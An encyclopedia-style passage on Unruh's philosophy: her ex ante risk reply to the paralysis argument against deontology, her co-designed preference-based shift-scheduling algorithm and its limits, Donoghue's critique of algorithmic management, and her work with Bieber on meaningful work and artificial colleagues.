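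Suppose the outing indirectly causes 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits of equal size, and a harm counts double if someone does it rather than allows it. The outing scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If she stays at home, she has no reason to expect fewer harms or more benefits, but she merely allows them, so the harms don't count double. Staying at home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The benefit of a carton of milk is too small to make up the difference, so she should stay at home. By the same reasoning, she should do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

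A modest surplus of benefits would not help, as a summary by the Global Priorities Institute notes. With 1,100 benefits, the outing would still score −900. The argument would fail if benefits someone brings about also counted double, because an outing with equal harms and benefits would then score zero. Unruh rejects the agency view, which in its strong form counts benefits this way. The imposition view lowers the score further, because the outing will also prevent some benefits that people would otherwise have enjoyed.

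MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the driver also cannot ignore effects just because she cannot foresee them. They reject the suggestion that she may disregard any outcome whose probability is below a fixed threshold, because a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large when a million are. They also argue that she can still be doing harm when the harm depends on other people's choices. Someone who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, for example, is actively involved in the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders.

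"The Paralysis Argument" treats the conclusion that we should stay at home as absurd, and uses it against the principles that lead to it. It suggests that a deontologist could escape the conclusion by accepting a highly demanding duty of beneficence with a long-term focus. If harms count twice as much as benefits, and the driver's activities were expected to produce 3,000 benefits for every 1,000 harms, going out would score 1,000. But a deontologist who took this way out would accept something close to the duty Unruh denies.

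### Unruh's reply

In *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, Unruh (2023) answers the argument by limiting when the doctrine applies. Her answer depends on ex ante risk, the risk someone faces before anyone knows how things will turn out.

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing harm only when the behaviour increases someone's ex ante risk of suffering harm.
2. The unforeseeable effects of an ordinary outing do not increase anyone's ex ante risk.
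3. So those effects do not make the outing harder to justify than staying at home.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reverses the first premise by using the words "does not increase". This must be a slip, because the doctrine would then apply to buying milk but not to poisoning someone's tea. With the premise as given above, the 1,000 harms no longer count double. Going out and staying at home both score zero, so the driver may go out for milk.

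The first premise fits what many people think about vaccination. A vaccine may kill a few children whom nobody can identify in advance, but if it lowers every child's risk of dying, few would regard the doctor who gives it as a poisoner. A harder case is a town that draws lots, kills the loser and uses his organs to save five other people. Adopting the scheme may lower everyone's risk of death, but by the time the surgeon operates, he knows whose risk he is raising, so the doctrine applies to the killing. The driver never knows in advance whom her outing will harm.

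MacAskill and Mogensen give an example that challenges this premise more strongly. Rolling a pair of enchanted dice will either save a life or kill someone, with roughly equal chances, and the person who rolls them gains a dollar. They think rolling is clearly wrong on standard deontological views. Unruh can agree if the dice would save someone already in danger and kill someone who was safe, because rolling raises the safe person's risk. But if everyone is equally likely to be the one saved or the one killed, her premise removes the special objection to rolling. Many deontologists will find that hard to accept, and it is the main drawback of her reply.

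The second premise is plausible if risk depends on the driver's evidence. She has no more reason to think that going out will lead to any particular person's death than that it will prevent it. The same is true of people who might never exist. Her trip may cause the birth of someone who goes on to suffer, but as far as she can tell, staying at home is just as likely to do so. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a related objection, according to which an action is justified if it is at least as good in expectation for everyone as the alternatives and better for someone. They reject it, but Unruh's premise is narrower because it concerns only when doing harm has extra weight.

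The reply therefore works against the paralysis argument for anyone who accepts what it implies about the dice, and it does so without a demanding duty to improve the far future. But real outings also carry foreseeable risks. Driving, for example, slightly increases the chance that a pedestrian will be hurt. The reply should therefore be refined to give extra weight only to that added risk. If the extra weight applied to every distant effect of the journey, even a tiny risk to a pedestrian would make all 1,000 harms count double again, and the driver would have to stay at home.

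## Algorithms that manage workers

Unruh has also worked on how firms decide who works where and when. Some firms rely partly on algorithmic management, which is software that supports or replaces managers' decisions, such as assigning tasks and shifts. In Munich, Unruh joined engineers and social scientists who built a scheduling program that takes account of what workers want. This work does not depend on her argument about the far future, but both raise the problem of how to add up what matters to different people.

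### Autonomy at work

Unruh, Charlotte Haid, Johannes Fottner and Tim Büthe developed a framework for autonomy at work in *Human Autonomy in Algorithmic Management* (2022). Unruh draws on it in *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), an essay for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). In the essay, autonomy means the control and discretion workers have over their day-to-day work. A gardener who decides which beds to weed first has more autonomy than a warehouse picker who follows instructions from a headset.

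Unruh, Haid and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry*, start from a broader idea of autonomy, as people's power to make their own choices and live by their own values. They point out that workers on factory lines and in warehouses often have little autonomy to begin with, since they rarely choose their hours, their tasks or how to do them. Scheduling software can make this worse by breaking the work into smaller pieces. It can also help, for example when an app lets workers swap shifts without waiting for a manager to decide.

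The broader idea covers harms that the narrower one may not cover. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported on a Starbucks worker whose erratic, software-generated schedule made it very hard to combine the job with childcare and education. The worker could have had this problem even with plenty of discretion behind the counter. Unruh and her colleagues add that firms can use short-notice scheduling to pass their business risks to staff. If a café calls people in only when its software predicts a rush, the staff lose money on a quiet afternoon instead of the café.

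Scheduling by hand has its own faults. A manager may favour some employees. A team that fills in its own rota can have more autonomy, but the majority may outvote the same few people every time and leave them with the hardest shifts.

### How the Munich program builds a schedule

Unruh co-wrote *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* (Haid, Stohrer et al., 2022), which describes a scheduling program the team designed for logistics firms. They reviewed 31 earlier papers on assigning people to jobs and found that the most common aim was to keep costs down. Their program looks for the schedule that best fits the workers' preferences.

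Each worker first fills in a survey, which takes five to ten minutes. It has four categories with two options each, such as travelling often or rarely, and working with outsiders or in an internal team. The worker picks one option in each category and divides 100 points among the categories according to how much each matters. A job's score is the sum of the points in the categories where it matches the worker's choice. In the paper's example, an employee gives 40 points to strategic planning, 25 to working with outsiders, 20 to travelling rarely and 15 to coordinating people. A job that matches only on planning and travel scores 60.

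The program then looks for the schedule with the highest total score:

total = Σ x(e,s,j) × p(e,j)

Here x(e,s,j) is 1 if worker e does job j in shift s, and 0 otherwise, and p(e,j) is worker e's score for job j, from 0 to 100. The sum runs over all workers, shifts and jobs.

The program must staff every shift. It cannot give anyone two jobs in the same shift, schedule people who are absent or unqualified, or break the limits on their working hours. Workers can say how much they want to rotate between jobs, but the program may override this preference. In her IFOW essay, Unruh also mentions rotation for ergonomic reasons, which keeps people from repeating the same movements all week. The manager chooses among the schedules the program suggests, and workers can give feedback after a day or a week.

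Suppose Mona and Ray are both due to work on Tuesday morning, when one post is on site and the other involves travel. The posts are otherwise alike. Both workers would rather stay on site, but Ray puts 70 of his points on travel and Mona puts only 30. Both posts match all of Mona's other preferences but few of Ray's, which gives these invented scores:

| Worker | On-site post | Travelling post |
|---|---|---|
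| Mona | 100 | 70 |
| Ray | 80 | 10 |

If Mona stays on site, the total is 100 + 10 = 110. If Ray stays, it is 80 + 70 = 150. The program therefore sends Mona travelling, even though she has the higher score for the on-site post, because travelling would lower Ray's score more than hers. If Ray were not qualified for the on-site post, Mona would get it whatever the scores.

This seems reasonable for one Tuesday. But if the same two posts come up every week, Mona may travel every week, because the formula doesn't account for taking turns. She could also exaggerate how much travel matters to her. If she put 90 points on it, her score for the travelling post would fall to 10, and she would get the on-site post by 110 to 90. Haid and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

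A program that maximises a total within fixed limits resembles what Unruh calls constrained utilitarianism. Unruh can help design such a program without contradicting herself, because a firm may choose this rule for sharing out shifts even if people have no general duty to do the most good. Mona can still make a version of Mogensen's complaint about adding up benefits, because the total being as high as possible does not explain why she should be the one who travels every week.

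Haid and colleagues tested the program's speed with five employees, three jobs and ten shifts, then increased the number of employees to 100. The program found the best schedule every time, usually within seconds, and took about a minute on average for 100 employees, which is fast enough for most firms. The team had not yet tried it in a realistic workplace, so they could not tell whether workers would be happier with the schedules or feel more in control.

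### What the survey can miss

In 2024 Unruh warned against expecting too much from programs like this one. She questions whether all preferences can or should be turned into numbers. A man who wants to work beside a recently bereaved friend may not want to say how many points that is worth. Preferences also change, so someone who was happy to travel in March may have a baby in June, and a program with old data will keep assigning them trips. Unruh also asks how to protect workers' privacy, how the system should settle conflicts and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

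She adds that a survey may leave out what matters most. For example, a worker may badly want a certain shift pattern but only be able to state preferences about tasks. The formula in the 2022 paper has this gap, since it gives each job a single score regardless of when the shift starts. The team also chose the survey's categories after interviewing logistics planners, who may not know what the workers would have included.

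A firm could skip the survey and predict preferences from data about its workers. Unruh objects that even an accurate prediction takes away the act of choosing. Asking your sister to book your holiday is different from finding that she has booked it without asking. Some workers would still be glad to have one less form to fill in, so a firm could preserve their choice by letting workers decide whether to use predictions.

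Workers may also have no say in whether the firm uses the software, what it is for or how it works. This is Unruh's most demanding point, because improving the survey would not address it. Unruh suggests that the Munich program might give workers more autonomy than a program that ignores their preferences. But a team that had always written its own rota could lose control if the firm replaced the rota with the program without giving the team a say.

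Unruh and colleagues consider that accountability requires a firm that hands scheduling to software to have at least someone who can change the schedule and deal with complaints. This may not be enough in practice, because a busy manager with a finished schedule for a hundred people has little reason to look at it closely. Unruh also wants workers to help govern the technology. IFOW's procedure for assessing workplace algorithms involves them from the time a firm designs or buys a system.

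### Donoghue's objection

In *Freedom under algorithms*, Donoghue (2025) argues that algorithmic management seriously threatens workers' freedom. On the view of freedom Donoghue uses, people are free when they can shape their lives through their own choices, which requires them to foresee reasonably well what those choices will lead to. Donoghue imagines a diner who always orders the healthiest dish but gets a random one from the kitchen, so her choices do nothing for her health.

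Donoghue thinks algorithmic management puts workers in a similar position for two reasons. The first is that machine-learning systems work out their own rules from data, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular decision. These systems also tend to become less predictable as they get better at handling new situations. The second reason is that workers cannot get to know software the way they get to know a human manager, whose reactions they can often guess.

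Most of the evidence comes from delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Couriers told Donoghue that platforms had deactivated people for no apparent reason. Deactivation cuts off their work, and an explanation afterwards does little to help. In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, two in three had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and 81 percent said driving for the apps was their main source of income. Donoghue also cites research showing that drivers accept passengers they think are dangerous because they fear deactivation, although Uber's policy allows them to cancel.

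This is good evidence that many drivers live with damaging uncertainty, but weaker evidence that software is the cause. The drivers are independent contractors, and they would also fear a human boss who could dismiss them at any moment without giving a reason. Donoghue recognises that contractor status is part of the problem. A drivers' organisation also helped run the survey, so people who had lost their accounts may have been more likely to answer it.

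Unruh and Donoghue disagree about how much good design can achieve. Unruh thinks software can increase workers' autonomy if it gives them real choices and they help decide how the firm uses it. Donoghue thinks systems that keep adapting to new data are unavoidably unpredictable, so better explanations would not solve the problem.

The technical part of Donoghue's argument applies less well to the Munich program. Donoghue accepts that people who know the rules of a traditional program can predict its results from its inputs, and the Munich program follows explicit rules. But Mona does not know how Ray has divided his points, so even if she understood every rule, she could not predict where she will work next week. The firm could largely solve this by publishing the schedule well in advance. The social part of the argument would apply if the program replaced the manager, but the Munich design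 keeps the manager.

Donoghue's argument also shows that defining autonomy as control over day-to-day work is too narrow. Someone may have much control during a shift and still be unable to book a dentist's appointment because she does not know when her next shift will be. Unruh and her colleagues do recognise that short-notice schedules make planning harder. Autonomy at work should therefore include foresight as well as control, and a preference survey does not give workers foresight.

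### Meaningful work and artificial colleagues

Searches found no publication by Unruh on superintelligence, AI alignment or rights-based AI governance. Her recent work on AI is about what people get from their jobs besides pay, and she leads a project at Southampton called *Meaningfulness and Automation*.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have argued that automation threatens meaningful work by leaving people with less to achieve. In a talk, Unruh replied that work can remain meaningful even if automation reduces achievement, because meaning is more subjective than many people think. A baker whose machines now knead the dough may find her job as meaningful as before because she loves feeding the village. One difficulty for this view is that employers might try to make workers feel better about a job without improving it.

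Unruh and the philosopher Friedemann Bieber have also written about relationships between colleagues. In *Collegial Relationships and the Non-Monetary Goods of Work* (2025), they argue that collaborative relationships are an important kind that other philosophers had left out. Two software developers who build a product together, for example, share both the experience and the achievement. Earlier work had described friendships at work and professional relationships, in which colleagues support and recognise each other.

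Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, consider whether AI agents that make plans, act on them and interact with workers could be good colleagues. They think such agents can give help and encouragement, and may make some shared achievements possible. But they argue that AI cannot fully provide solidarity, recognition or friendship. Solidarity often means putting your own projects aside for someone else, and AI agents have no projects they care about. They also argue that a convincing imitation of friendship would not be enough, because we would be upset to learn that our friends were actors who did not care about us.

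Bieber and Unruh also consider future AI systems that do have inner lives. They expect the needs and perceptions of such systems to be so unlike ours that shared experience would still be limited. This part of the argument is less convincing, because they accept that sniffer dogs can give some emotional support even though a dog's experience is very different from a person's. They say dogs are still more like us than machines are, but it is hard to know whether that would be true of every future system.

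Their worry about power does not depend on what AI can feel. They expect managers to control the AI systems in most firms, and if those systems monitor staff, workers may stop chatting or complaining to each other about their working conditions.

Bieber and Unruh propose a principle for governments and self-regulating industries. When policymakers consider how a policy affects relationships between colleagues, they should give strict priority to people's opportunities for good relationships with human colleagues. More contact with AI could not make up for losing those opportunities. The principle does not ban artificial colleagues, and policymakers may still decide that other benefits, such as efficiency, matter more.

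Nicholas Carroll objects that the principle gives too little guidance and proposes an amended version. Bieber and Unruh (2025) respond in *Debating the Priority of Human Collegial Relationships*. The original principle rules out the argument that AI can fully replace human colleagues, but it may have little effect on actual decisions. Suppose a night guard loses a short daily handover with a human colleague and gains an AI assistant that keeps him company for hours. Under the principle, this is a loss for collegial relationships, but a policymaker could count the guard's reduced loneliness as a gain in well-being and approve the assistant anyway.
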